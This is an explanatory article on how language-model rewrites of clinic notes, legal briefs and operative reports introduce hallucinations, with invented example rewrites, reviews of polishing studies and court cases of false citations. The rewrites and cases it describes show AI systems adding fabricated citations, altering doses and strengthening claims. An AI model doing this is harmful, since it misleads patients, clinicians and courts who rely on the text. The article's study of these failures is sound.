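# Hallucination risks of AI text rewriting in healthcare, law and surgery

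## What happens when a language model is asked to improve a text

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people in hospitals, law firms and surgical departments use them to rework existing text. A doctor might ask for a tidier version of a hurried clinic note, a lawyer for a more readable version of a draft brief, and a surgical department for a consent form that patients can follow. The source text is the original, and rewriting means producing a new version of it that should say the same thing.

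A language model's rewrite usually reads well, which makes errors and omissions hard to notice. It may contain a hallucination, which is output that is false or that the source text does not support. Lawyers have filed briefs after a model's rewrite added false citations. The rewrite may also leave out part of the source.

### Generating a copy, token by token

The model receives the request and the source text as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From that sequence it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence, and the computation runs again. For a request r, a source text s and a rewrite of n tokens, the probability of the whole rewrite y is a product of these steps:

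$$P(y \mid r, s) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid r, s, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The model generates every token of the rewrite this way, including the ones that look copied. Suppose a note says "metoprolol 25 mg twice daily" (metoprolol is a heart and blood-pressure drug). When the model reaches the dose, the source text makes "25" overwhelmingly likely, and "25" usually appears. But the model chooses it by probability, as it does every other word. Nothing in the process guarantees that names, numbers or quotations stay the same, and generation does not include a final check against the original. Patterns from training can also make a schedule that often follows the drug's name in other documents more likely, even when the note gives a different one.

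Chat products usually pick tokens with some randomness, so two runs of the same request can differ. Removing the randomness does not prevent errors. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that rewrites changed the certainty of their sources more often when the model always chose the most probable token.

Unlike a language model, a traditional spelling checker compares each word with a dictionary, marks the ones it cannot find, and changes only those the user agrees to change. It leaves the dose as written, whereas a generated rewrite keeps the dose only if the model reproduces it. Summaries can likewise either copy whole sentences from the source or paraphrase it, and Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, note that those that paraphrase are more prone to hallucination.

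Some software lets the model issue targeted edits, such as search-and-replace commands, and leaves the rest of the file unchanged. This very likely helps with small jobs, such as fixing three typos in a letter, but the one large test of harder work had discouraging results. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had models make an edit and then reverse it, repeatedly, on documents from 52 professional domains, and measured how much of the original came back. Four OpenAI models scored about 6 points lower, on average, when they had tools for reading files, writing files and running code than when they wrote out the whole document. However, the tool setup was basic, and the models often used it to write out the files themselves anyway.

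### Four kinds of error

An addition is a fact, citation, quotation or piece of advice that the source text did not contain. An alteration is a detail that the model changed, such as a dose, a date or a "not". An omission is a detail that the model left out. A strengthened claim is a statement that the model made more certain or more general than it was in the source.

The texts in this table are invented, one set for each sector. An enterotomy is a hole in the bowel, and the ureter is the tube that carries urine from kidney to bladder.

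| Sector | Invented source text | Invented rewrite | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic note | Pt denies chest pain. Possible penicillin allergy (childhood rash, unconfirmed). Continue metoprolol 25 mg twice daily. Recheck BP in 2 weeks. | The patient reports no chest pain and is allergic to penicillin. Continue metoprolol 25 mg once daily and reduce salt intake. | Strengthened claim: "possible" allergy becomes a definite one. Alteration: twice daily becomes once daily. Addition: the advice on salt. Omissions: the childhood rash and the blood-pressure recheck. |
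| Legal sentence | The supplier's delay in March may amount to a breach of clause 14.2, unless its notice of 3 April was valid. | The supplier's delay in March was a breach of clause 14.2, as courts have consistently held in comparable cases. | Strengthened claim: "may amount to" becomes "was". Omission: the exception for a valid notice. Addition: the appeal to other cases. |
| Operative finding | Small bowel adherent to abdominal wall; adhesions divided. No enterotomy seen. Left ureter not identified. | The surgeon divided dense adhesions between small bowel and abdominal wall without bowel injury, and identified and preserved the left ureter. | Additions: "dense" and "preserved". Strengthened claim: no hole seen becomes no injury. Alteration: "not identified" becomes "identified". |

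Each rewrite is better prose than its source, and a reader who saw only the right-hand version would have little reason to question it. Changing "denies chest pain" to "reports no chest pain" is harmless paraphrase. The ureter rewrite is the worst because its new wording is exactly what readers expect in an operative report.

Researchers usually sort hallucinations into two groups. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) calls hallucinations "intrinsic" if they misuse material from the source and "extrinsic" if they add material that nobody could infer from it. Paraphrase and fair inference count as neither. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines intrinsic hallucinations as those that contradict the source. If a source gives 2019 as the year the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine and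 the summary gives 2021, the error is intrinsic. A statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts is extrinsic, and may be true.

Alterations mostly count as contradictions of the source, and additions as material that goes beyond it. Omissions and strengthened claims are harder to classify. After an omission, every remaining sentence may be accurate and supported, so a search for hallucinations finds nothing. A strengthened claim expresses more certainty than its source, but its subject, names and numbers still match. The labels have also changed meaning. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) classifies output that the input does not support as intrinsic, and uses "extrinsic" for output inconsistent with the model's training data. An invented citation in a brief can therefore be called intrinsic or extrinsic, depending on which definitions a study uses.

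Whether a true addition counts as an error depends on the kind of text. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept accurate background knowledge in a news summary, although more than 90% of the information their systems added from outside the source was wrong. Those systems were all older than today's chatbots. A signed record calls for a stricter standard. Cutting down on salt may be sound advice for the patient in the table, but the note now implies that the clinician gave that advice when they did not.

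In medicine, the measured hallucination rate depends on how much inference is allowed. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Augnito Research, 2026) used automated judges to check clinical notes that a model had written from 100 conversations between doctors and patients. A judge that required explicit support in the transcript flagged 35% of the notes' claims as hallucinated. A judge that allowed reasonable clinical inference flagged 9%, close to the 10% that human annotators flagged. Under the second standard, "likely peptic ulcer disease" is supported by burning stomach pain and antacid use, but a family history of diabetes is a hallucination if the patient denied having one. Writing a note from a conversation requires interpretation, but when a model rewrites a finished note, the clinician has already done the interpreting, so the literal standard seems safer.

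### Why models produce plausible falsehoods

Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, ties the persistence of hallucinations to the fact that models predict likely words, which may not be true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, think this explanation is too narrow. They compare generating valid statements with the yes-or-no task of judging whether a statement is valid. Generating only valid statements is in a sense harder, since it involves making that judgment for every candidate. They prove that a model's error rate in generating statements after its first stage of training is at least about twice its error rate on the yes-or-no task, minus some terms that are often small. This holds for any model that developers fit to the distribution of language, whether or not it works word by word.

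The effect is strongest for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur there only once, the first-stage model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Legal citations seem similar, though Kalai and colleagues do not extend their argument to them. A model can easily learn the regular format of a citation, but whether a particular volume and page contains a relevant case follows no such pattern.

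Later training could teach models to say "I don't know" when they are unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess that might be right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so a model that developers tune to such tests learns to guess.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents this statistical account alongside a mathematical proof by other researchers that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. The proof does not show how often a model will make errors when rewriting a two-paragraph clinic note. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives a third account, in which human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and models tuned on those ratings learn the same bias.

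It is unclear how much of this applies to rewriting. The theory of missing facts was developed for questions whose answer the model may lack, but in a rewrite the correct dose is in the input. The theory therefore explains an invented citation much better than a changed dose. The preference account would fit strengthened claims, but Belem and colleagues list it only as a hypothesis. They did test another explanation, that models raise the certainty of claims they already tend to endorse, and found no meaningful correlation.

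### What "improve" leaves open

"Improve this" is an open-ended request because it does not specify what may change and what must stay, whereas "Correct spelling only" is bounded because it permits only spelling changes. The model generates its output token by token in both cases, but the bounded request makes it more likely to copy the rest of the text faithfully and gives the user a standard for checking the result.

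When a model is asked to improve a text, quality and content are hard to separate. Strong briefs tend to cite more authority than weak ones, so a model can make a brief look stronger by adding another case. Clear clinic notes often reach a firm conclusion, so deleting the word "possible" may be the quickest way to make a note clearer. A consent form that lists four risks is easier to read than one that lists eleven. In all three documents, a model can satisfy the wording of the request by changing something the author needed to keep. This argument is based on what the instruction permits, and some parts of it have better evidence than others.

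The best evidence that the wording of the request matters comes from revisions of research papers. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT, using different instructions. When asked only to polish, no model's revisions contained more unsupported qualifications than the originals. When asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, OpenAI's GPT-6-astra added such qualifications to almost every paragraph that analysed results, and in about 40% of those paragraphs it withdrew at least one of the original claims. Asking for scientific accuracy, without mentioning reviewers, had much the same effect.

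A language model asked to improve a text can also weaken its claims. A user who types "make this better" might want the wording polished or the claims made easier to defend, and these two revisions produce different claims. Two doctoral students who read the papers in full judged most of the withdrawals they checked to be warranted. The added qualifications were mostly redundant. Even when a withdrawal is warranted, a lawyer or doctor is left with a text that takes a position its author did not choose.

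Liao and colleagues' result does not show that asking a model to "polish" a text is safe. Their headline measures count added doubts and weakened claims, so they would miss a rewrite that changed "may" to "is". Belem and colleagues tested for such increases in certainty in single sentences from science and radiology. Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, even when asked only to paraphrase. In one case, a radiologist had offered chronic lung disease as one possible explanation of a finding, and the paraphrase gave it as the explanation. The study did not test legal text.

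A language model can also make claims broader. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, describe three ways this happens. A result about a stated share of patients becomes a statement about patients in general, "was effective" in a trial becomes "is effective", and a finding becomes a recommendation. Summarising is a looser task than rewriting, but one of their results is directly relevant to how to word a request. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies, which doesn't specify what they may change, nearly doubled the odds of an overgeneral conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary.

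A language model can change a text's meaning even when asked only to correct its grammar. In an example from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), a student had written that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". A grammar-only edit deleted "perhaps" and reversed the comparison of benefits and drawbacks behind the conclusion. The model had also been given an expert's feedback on the essay, which may have led it to make larger changes.

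None of these experiments directly tests whether the word "improve" makes a model more likely to add authority to a brief or list fewer risks on a form.

### Why a small error rate still matters

Suppose that each sentence of a rewrite has a 1% chance of a changed meaning. The figure is an illustration and not a measurement, and most people would call a 99% success rate good. If the sentences are independent, the chance that all 60 sentences of a document survive is 0.99 multiplied by itself 60 times, or about 0.55. The chance of at least one change is

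1 − 0.99^60 ≈ 0.45, or about 45%.

At a rate of one sentence in a thousand, the same document still has a chance of about 6%.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is its weak point. Laban and colleagues found that models got through some rounds of editing almost perfectly, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single round. These occasional failures accounted for about 80% of the total loss. Their tasks involved heavy restructuring, and light polishing may behave differently. But if errors cluster, fewer documents contain any, and those that do contain more. At a 1% error rate, a 60-sentence document has 0.6 changed sentences on average. If every affected document had exactly three, only 20% of documents would be affected. Without any assumption about clustering, the share could be anywhere from 1%, if all 60 sentences fail together, to 60%, if no document has more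 than one change.

In the same experiments, the weaker models damaged texts mostly by deleting content, while the strongest did so mostly by corrupting it. A missing paragraph shortens the document, but a wrong dose doesn't, so a reviewer has to compare the rewrite with the source line by line to find it.

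## Experiments that measure how polishing changes meaning

Estimates of how often polishing changes a text's meaning depend heavily on how researchers define and measure meaning. The main experiment, by Abdulhai and colleagues, has two parts. In the user study, people wrote an essay with or without a chatbot. In the revision study, models edited essays that students had already finished.

### Essays written with a chatbot

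For the user study, Abdulhai and colleagues recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 people to write without a chatbot and 55 to have access to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which they could use however they liked. They then divided the 55 into two groups by use. Twenty-eight had used the chatbot lightly or not at all, for example to look for arguments or get comments on a draft. The other 27 were heavy users, who had generated much of their text with it.

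Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each essay answered yes, no or neither. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the control essays had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been. Light users' essays resembled those of the control group.

The result is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers randomised access to the chatbot, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People with no strong view about money and happiness may be more willing to hand over the writing. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the heavy users' essays fail to convey their actual opinions. This is plausible, but the study has no record of those opinions from beforehand, since the opening questionnaire asked about writing habits and attitudes to AI and not about the essay question.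 Much of the text was also new writing rather than rewriting.

Heavy users in the user study also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the control group did, yet they were about as satisfied with the result. This may matter more to a hospital or law firm than the previous finding, because it suggests that people can notice a text no longer sounds like them and still accept it.

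### How far a rewrite moves a text

The revision study is closer to what a lawyer or doctor does with a draft. It uses 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert gave each student written feedback, and the student revised the essay. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with and without the same feedback, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. They asked the models for a general revision, a "minimal" edit, a grammar edit, an expansion, or the completion of an essay from its first paragraph.

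The researchers measured changes in meaning with embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They computed an embedding for every draft and revision, reduced the lists to two dimensions for plotting, and looked at how far each essay had moved. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in many different directions, while the models' revisions moved them further, mostly in the same direction, and into a part of the plot where no student's essay lay.

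This measure would almost certainly register a harmless rewording as a change. An embedding depends on the words, so "denies chest pain" and "reports no chest pain" normally get slightly different lists of numbers. A model that faithfully rephrases every sentence will therefore score higher than a student who keeps most of their own sentences. The students' revisions are a good baseline for how much authors change their own work, but they can't show how much of a model's higher score comes from rewording alone.

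The study's vocabulary measure has the same problem, more clearly, because it only compares how often each word occurs in the two versions. If a model replaced every word with a perfect synonym, the revision would get the highest possible score and mean the same thing. Students mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose revisions moved the essays least, averaged 0.476 on general revisions with feedback. Models clearly replace much more of the wording than students do, but this doesn't by itself show that they change the meaning.

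Embeddings can also miss a serious change. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of similarity to compare prompts in *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, and caution that it measures how close two texts are in topic and does not establish that they are equivalent. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate checker for each kind of document in their experiments, and found that general-purpose similarity measures captured at most a quarter of the variation in the checkers' scores. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g ruins the dish, while changing it to 0.2 kg leaves the amount the same. Similarly, changing "not identified" to "identified" in an operative report would reverse the finding but probably move the report's embedding very little.

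Experiments can separate rewording from a change of meaning by including a rewrite that isn't meant to improve the text. Chen and Chen (2026) did this in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, which studied whether readers can still detect rudeness, distress and similar signals after polishing. They used software to translate each message into German and back. This changed about 21% of the tokens, but at least 89% of each social signal survived. Using the same control on the student essays would show how much of the movement comes from rewording alone.

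The study's finding that even grammar-only edits change meaning holds mainly for requests that included the expert's feedback. With feedback, grammar edits by Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini moved the essays by 0.033 and 0.042 on one embedding model. Without feedback, the shifts were 0.012 and 0.013, about a third as large. The feedback covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so adding it to a grammar request gave the model conflicting instructions. Most people who want their grammar checked don't include feedback on their argument.

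The label "minimal" edit is misleading because the instruction was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which is an open-ended request with a length limit. Measured with a second embedding model, the same two models moved the essays by 0.347 and 0.240 under this request without feedback, compared with 0.039 and 0.051 for grammar edits. The revision study is therefore good evidence that open-ended requests change essays a lot, but much weaker evidence that grammar requests do.

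The revised texts are more convincing than the embedding distances because readers can see the changes directly. One student's opening paragraph gave four objections to self-driving cars, including lost profits in other industries and situations the software could not handle, before siding with the cars. GPT-5-mini's general revision omitted the specific objections and said only that the technology was imperfect and would need development and regulation. It also strengthened the student's claim by calling continued investment and deployment "the responsible course", a recommendation the original paragraph had not made.

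In the user study, heavy users' essays relied more on statistics and expert opinion than the control group's did. This is harmless in an essay about happiness, but in a legal brief every appeal to authority needs a real source.

### What people find when they compare the versions

Researchers who read the rewrites closely did find invented sources. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked six openly available models to improve argumentative texts, including the same essays on self-driving cars. They excluded two models whose output was barely legible and scored the rest with 57 automatic measures. Most texts became shorter, with longer words and merged sentences, and their scores for coherence and persuasiveness nearly always rose. Two reviewers compared originals with revisions by a version of Llama 3.1, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 79% of the time.

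Huber and Niklaus also manually compared ten randomly chosen texts from each dataset with Llama's revisions. When the original cited references, the model added others that it had made up. The paper gives no count, and the sample is too small to estimate a rate. The researchers describe the model as copying the style of the original, and extra citations fit the style of a text that already cites sources, as nearly every legal brief does.

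Huber and Niklaus nonetheless conclude that the meaning of the texts does not change. Their measures of meaning cover sentiment, grammar and coherence, and how sentences relate to one another. None of these involves comparing the claims in the two versions or checking a source, so adding a well-formatted false reference would probably not affect the results. The measures could also miss omissions. A classifier found about five to nine fewer sentences stating a premise in each revised essay on self-driving cars. Huber and Niklaus suspect that the models merged premises into longer sentences, which fits their other results, but deleting premises would also lower the count.

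*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that polishing usually preserves meaning. The researchers collected sentences from scientific papers that make a claim about a table or figure, then had a model rewrite them and told it not to alter the facts. They asked it to correct the grammar, smooth the prose, make the sentence convincing to reviewers, or make it more cautious. In separate conditions, the model inserted a single word, either a hedge such as "roughly" or a decorative word such as "notable".

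Four of the paper's co-authors then compared 282 of the rewrites with their originals. In 81.8% of their judgments, the rewrite kept the original meaning. The figure was 90.0% for an inserted decorative word, 84.5% for an inserted hedge, 78.1% for cautious rewrites and 74.5% for rewrites meant to impress reviewers.

The annotators agreed much less about which claims had changed. Two people judged 109 of the claims, and they agreed on 78.9% of them. This sounds high, but 83% of those judgments were "preserved", so two people who handed out labels at random in that proportion would agree about 72% of the time (0.83² + 0.17²). Fleiss' kappa, a standard statistic, rescales agreement so that chance scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1:

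$$\kappa = \frac{0.789 - 0.718}{1 - 0.718} \approx 0.25$$

Wu and colleagues put more weight on another statistic, AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided labels and was 0.71. The two figures are compatible because the annotators agreed that changes were uncommon but agreed little more than chance would predict on where the changes were, which is what anyone checking a document needs to know. One annotator reported a change in 4.7% of cases and another in 32.7%, so the choice of checker could matter as much as the choice of request.

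The annotation rules also made it easy for a rewrite to count as "preserved". Putting "approximately" in front of a number counted as a change, but turning "consistently outperforms" into "arguably outperforms" did not, though a lawyer would treat those as different claims. In the two hedging conditions, the human check excluded rewrites with a hedge next to a number or comparison, which made up about a quarter of the cautious rewrites. On the other hand, the annotators did not check the grammar and fluency rewrites, which may well be safer than the rest.

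If 18% of such sentences change, a passage of twenty would contain three or four changed ones.

In a second test, Wu and colleagues had 11 models judge whether each claim matched its table or figure, before and after rewriting. For most models, accuracy did not fall significantly, and requests to improve grammar or fluency had little effect on average. Individual sentences could still change a lot. One original stated that a language model "excelled in Writing" and that further training led to a decline. In the version meant to impress reviewers, the model "attains peak performance" and its scores "markedly decline". One of the judging models accepted the original, which was correct, in nine runs out of ten, but never accepted the rewrite.

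### How the wording of the request matters

Chen and Chen compared four kinds of request directly. They used short texts such as tweets, online comments and reactions to news, and asked small open models to do one of the following:

- polish the message and keep its meaning
- fix only grammar, spelling and punctuation, and change nothing else
- make the message sound more professional
- polish the message but preserve the writer's exact tone, attitude and emotional intensity.

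People had already rated the original messages for toxicity, politeness, intensity of emotion, irony, empathy and distress. A separate model, which had learned from such ratings, then read each message before and after polishing. For most signals, Chen and Chen define retention as

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{correlation of the polished text's readings with the human ratings}}{\text{correlation of the original text's readings with the human ratings}}$$

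A score of 100% means the reading model can rank the writers from polite to rude as well from the rewritten messages as from the originals. The table shows results for the largest of the four models and for the one that rewrote the most.

| Model | Request | Tokens changed | Toxicity retained | Politeness retained | Distress retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Grammar only | 3% | 100% | 99% | 101% |
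| Qwen3-14B | Polish | 10% | 94% | 97% | 101% |
| Qwen3-14B | Preserve tone | 2% | 100% | 99% | 101% |
| Qwen3-14B | Professional | 29% | 60% | 81% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Grammar only | 6% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Polish | 36% | 42% | 67% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Preserve tone | 37% | 64% | 74% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Professional | 63% | 28% | 42% | 78% |

Rewriting weakened the toxicity and politeness signals most. Across all the conditions, the toxicity signal fell by about 9.7 percentage points and the politeness signal by 7.8 for each additional 10% of tokens changed, while the signals for irony, empathy, sentiment and topic each fell by less than one point. The translation into German and back kept 92% of toxicity and 89% of politeness, so rewording alone does not explain the loss. The models were removing the words that conveyed toxicity or politeness. When asked to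 polish, Llama deleted profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it. It turned "some drunk moron will start another one soon" into a bland prediction that another incident would occur.

Much of this information can't be recovered from the polished text. When Chen and Chen retrained the reading model on polished text, it recovered only 39% of the lost toxicity signal, because messages of very different hostility had become nearly identical. Removing rudeness is often the purpose of polishing an email, but in a witness statement, a patient's complaint or a note that records what a patient said, the tone may be evidence. Messages polished by Llama also read as more distressed than the originals at every level of distress, and the increase was largest for the calmest messages, which makes it harder to identify the people in real trouble.

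The grammar-only request was close to harmless. It is better evidence for limiting what a model may change than the grammar edits of Abdulhai and colleagues, because it ruled out all other changes and included no expert feedback. The results of the request to preserve tone are less encouraging. Qwen complied by changing almost nothing, but Llama rewrote as much as it did when asked only to polish, and over a third of the toxicity signal disappeared. Specifying what must stay the same helps only if the model follows the instruction, and users can't tell whether it did without comparing the texts.

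These were small models, and the readers were models too. The experiment measured tone, so it would not have detected a wrong dose or date.

Telling a model to be accurate seems to be a poor substitute for giving it a request with clear limits. The evidence comes from Peters and Chin-Yee, who tested summaries, not rewrites. They collected 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from scientific and medical journals, then checked whether each summary drew a broader conclusion than its source. They first tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2, and in March 2025 added ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek.

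ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 70B and DeepSeek overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the request. Summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader conclusions were justified. They judged the summaries against the original texts, which is also the right standard for a rewrite.

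The effect of asking for accuracy was clearest in ChatGPT-4o's summaries of medical abstracts. Of the 100 original abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of the summaries written after a plain request and 80 of those written after a request to avoid inaccuracies. For GPT-4 Turbo, on all 200 abstracts, the number of summaries with a broad conclusion rose only from 141 to 151. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that chatbots were twice as likely to overgeneralise when asked for accuracy, but the odds nearly doubled, while the share of affected summaries rose by less.

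It is unclear why the request backfired. One possibility is that "avoid inaccuracies" does not specify that "was effective" must stay in the past tense, and "is effective" hardly looks like an inaccuracy. A later paper, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025), compared how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret sentences that give no quantity, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Such sentences can lead to overgeneralisation, especially when different audiences read them differently.

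Reducing the randomness of the output does not reliably solve the problem either. In the summaries, it cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, but Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most probable token changed the certainty of claims more often. The rates from 2025 are also a poor guide to current chatbots. Liao and colleagues found that the much newer GPT-6-astra weakened claims when asked to make a paragraph hold up under review, so whether rewriting strengthens or weakens claims may depend on the model and the task.

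Lee and colleagues searched for prompt wordings that cause hallucinations. They started with 500 prompts, each based on a source text such as a recipe or a news story. One model edited the prompt, a second answered it, and a third scored the answer from 0 to 100 for hallucination. The editing model was given the score and tried again, and the researchers kept the prompt whose answer scored highest. With the small model Mistral-7B, the average score for unsupported additions rose from 25 to 82.

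The edits mainly cut material out of the prompt or deleted instructions to avoid unsupported claims or to admit that the source lacked the answer. Less than half a percent of edits explicitly asked for extra detail, with phrases such as "elaborate on". One edited prompt asked for a short summary of a news story and then told the model to "add any relevant details that you think are important". Someone who asks a chatbot to improve a draft and fill in any gaps gives it much the same permission to add material.

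The search shows that such wording can accompany hallucinations, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any single phrase. Because the search was designed to find failures, its rates don't measure how often they occur in ordinary use. In most of the tasks, older models answered questions about a source. Keeping the protective instructions did not always prevent hallucinations, since 640 of the 1,000 prompts that the researchers retained still had them. Strict checks included whether the source contained the answer and whether the prompt asked for nothing more. Of the 219 prompts that passed, 89 still produced an unsupported claim. Different models also failed on different prompts, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.19, so a list of phrases to avoid would probably not transfer well from one chatbot to another.

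### Repeated edits and legal wording

People often send a draft back to the model several times. Laban and colleagues tested this with 19 models by running ten of their edit-and-reverse pairs in a row. Over the 20 edits, the three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all the models was about half. Most models kept the content almost intact in only one of the 52 domains, Python code. Gemini, the best model, preserved at least 98% of the content in 11 domains.

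The first pair of edits did the most damage. GPT 5.4 scored 94.3 out of 100 after the first pair and 71.5 after the tenth. The first pair lowered the score by 5.7 points and the tenth by only 0.6. If every pair had destroyed the same share of what was left, the final score would have been about 56 (0.943^10 ≈ 0.56). Later pairs may have done less damage partly because most documents had fewer than ten editing tasks, so later rounds repeated earlier ones. Limiting a document to one round of AI editing would avoid most of the loss, but the first round needs the most checking.

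A high score after the first pair of edits did not guarantee a high final score. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 after one pair, but finished at 48.3 and 64.1.

In one task, the model split an accounting ledger into separate files by expense type and then merged them again in date order. A letter would probably lose far less than 25% of its content over twenty rounds of light copyediting.

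The experiments on essays, messages, abstracts and scientific claims did not measure error rates for contracts, statutes or court forms, where a single verb can determine the legal effect. "The tenant shall repair the roof" normally imposes a duty, while "the tenant may repair the roof" gives the tenant a choice. Because only one word differs, the two sentences would probably have similar embeddings. A useful test would need a custom checker, similar to those of Laban and colleagues, that extracts from each clause who must, may or must not do what, by when and with which exceptions, and compares the results before and after the rewrite.

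## Court briefs that gained false citations when AI improved the writing

A brief is the written argument that a lawyer files with a court, and citations to earlier decisions support most of its legal points. In the citation *Mata v. Avianca*, 678 F. Supp. 3d 443, 461 (S.D.N.Y. 2023), the parties' names are followed by the volume (678), the series of law reports (the Federal Supplement, third series), the page where the decision starts (443) and the page that supports the point (461). The brackets contain the year and the court, which is a federal trial court in New York. Judges must follow some earlier decisions and give weight to many others, so a good citation can win an argument. The judge and the other side can also use it to find the decision and check the point.

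*Mata* is the best-known case about invented citations. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's online database of court decisions, records that the lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When challenged, they filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026) observed that AI errors in briefs now often consist of false quotations or statements of law credited to real cases, which are harder to recognise than invented cases. An invented case is fairly easy to expose, because a search for its name or page number finds nothing or finds a different case. When a false quotation is credited to a real case, the citation is correct and the case may even be on the right subject, so a checker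 has to open the decision and look for the exact words. If the brief misdescribes the decision without quoting it, the checker has to read the decision.

The lawyers in *Mata* used ChatGPT to find cases. Other lawyers have told courts that they used AI only to improve their writing and that it added false citations. This is possible, since a model asked to improve essays in an experiment also added made-up references. It is much harder to establish whether this happened in a particular brief.

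### Two invented cases in an Oregon reply brief

The Green Building Initiative, an Oregon nonprofit, sued Green Globe Limited and others in federal court over a trademark. In May 2025 the court struck two of the defendants' counterclaims under a state law meant to stop lawsuits that punish people for speaking out. A party that wins a motion under that law can recover its legal fees. The nonprofit asked for $29,061.50 straight away, but the defendants wanted the court to wait until the case was over. David Bernstein, a lawyer at the firm Buchalter who had practised for about ten years, wrote the nonprofit's reply.

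*Hallucinated Citations Created When Using Generative AI*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes much of Bernstein's sworn account. He researched the law on Westlaw, a commercial database of court decisions, and put some of the cases he found into his draft. He then copied parts of the draft into Microsoft Copilot, leaving out anything with client information for privacy reasons, and asked it to improve the writing. He said he wanted it to fix grammar, spelling and badly phrased sentences. He pasted the revisions back into his document without reviewing them carefully because he was rushing to finish before a trip connected with a relative's terminal illness. He sent the draft to two colleagues without mentioning Copilot, and filed it on 14 October.

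The filed reply asserted that federal courts had "consistently held" that fee awards are appropriate right after such a motion, and it cited two cases. Judge Michael Simon looked for both and reported in *Opinion and Order Denying Plaintiff's Motion for Interim Attorney's Fees* that *Stell v. Cardenas* did not exist. Its Westlaw number matched no case, and its docket number belonged to a different lawsuit that Simon had presided over.

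Simon called the other case, *Page v. Parsons*, "almost real". The Oregon Court of Appeals decided a case of that name in 2012 about the same law, but the decision does not discuss when fees are due. The brief presented it as a federal decision from 2017. The citation gave the right volume number, 249, but the wrong page, and it named the Federal Supplement instead of the state's reports. A Missouri death-penalty case appears at the cited page. A program that predicts likely text could easily produce such a mixture of right and wrong details, and a lawyer who vaguely remembered *Page v. Parsons* could easily accept it.

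It is unclear whether Copilot also wrote the sentence that the two cases were supposed to support. Larsen, Bernstein and Speiss (2025), in *Response to Order to Show Cause by Plaintiff and Plaintiff's Counsel*, blamed Copilot for inserting the cases but did not say who wrote the sentence. If Bernstein wrote it without a supporting case, his draft had an obvious gap where a citation belonged, and Copilot filled it. If Copilot wrote it, Copilot strengthened the claim as well as adding the two cases. The original draft would settle the question. Larsen and colleagues did offer one real example, in which a federal court in Oregon granted such a motion in part in May 2009 and awarded fees that July, three years before the case ended, but one example doesn't show that courts have "consistently" done this.

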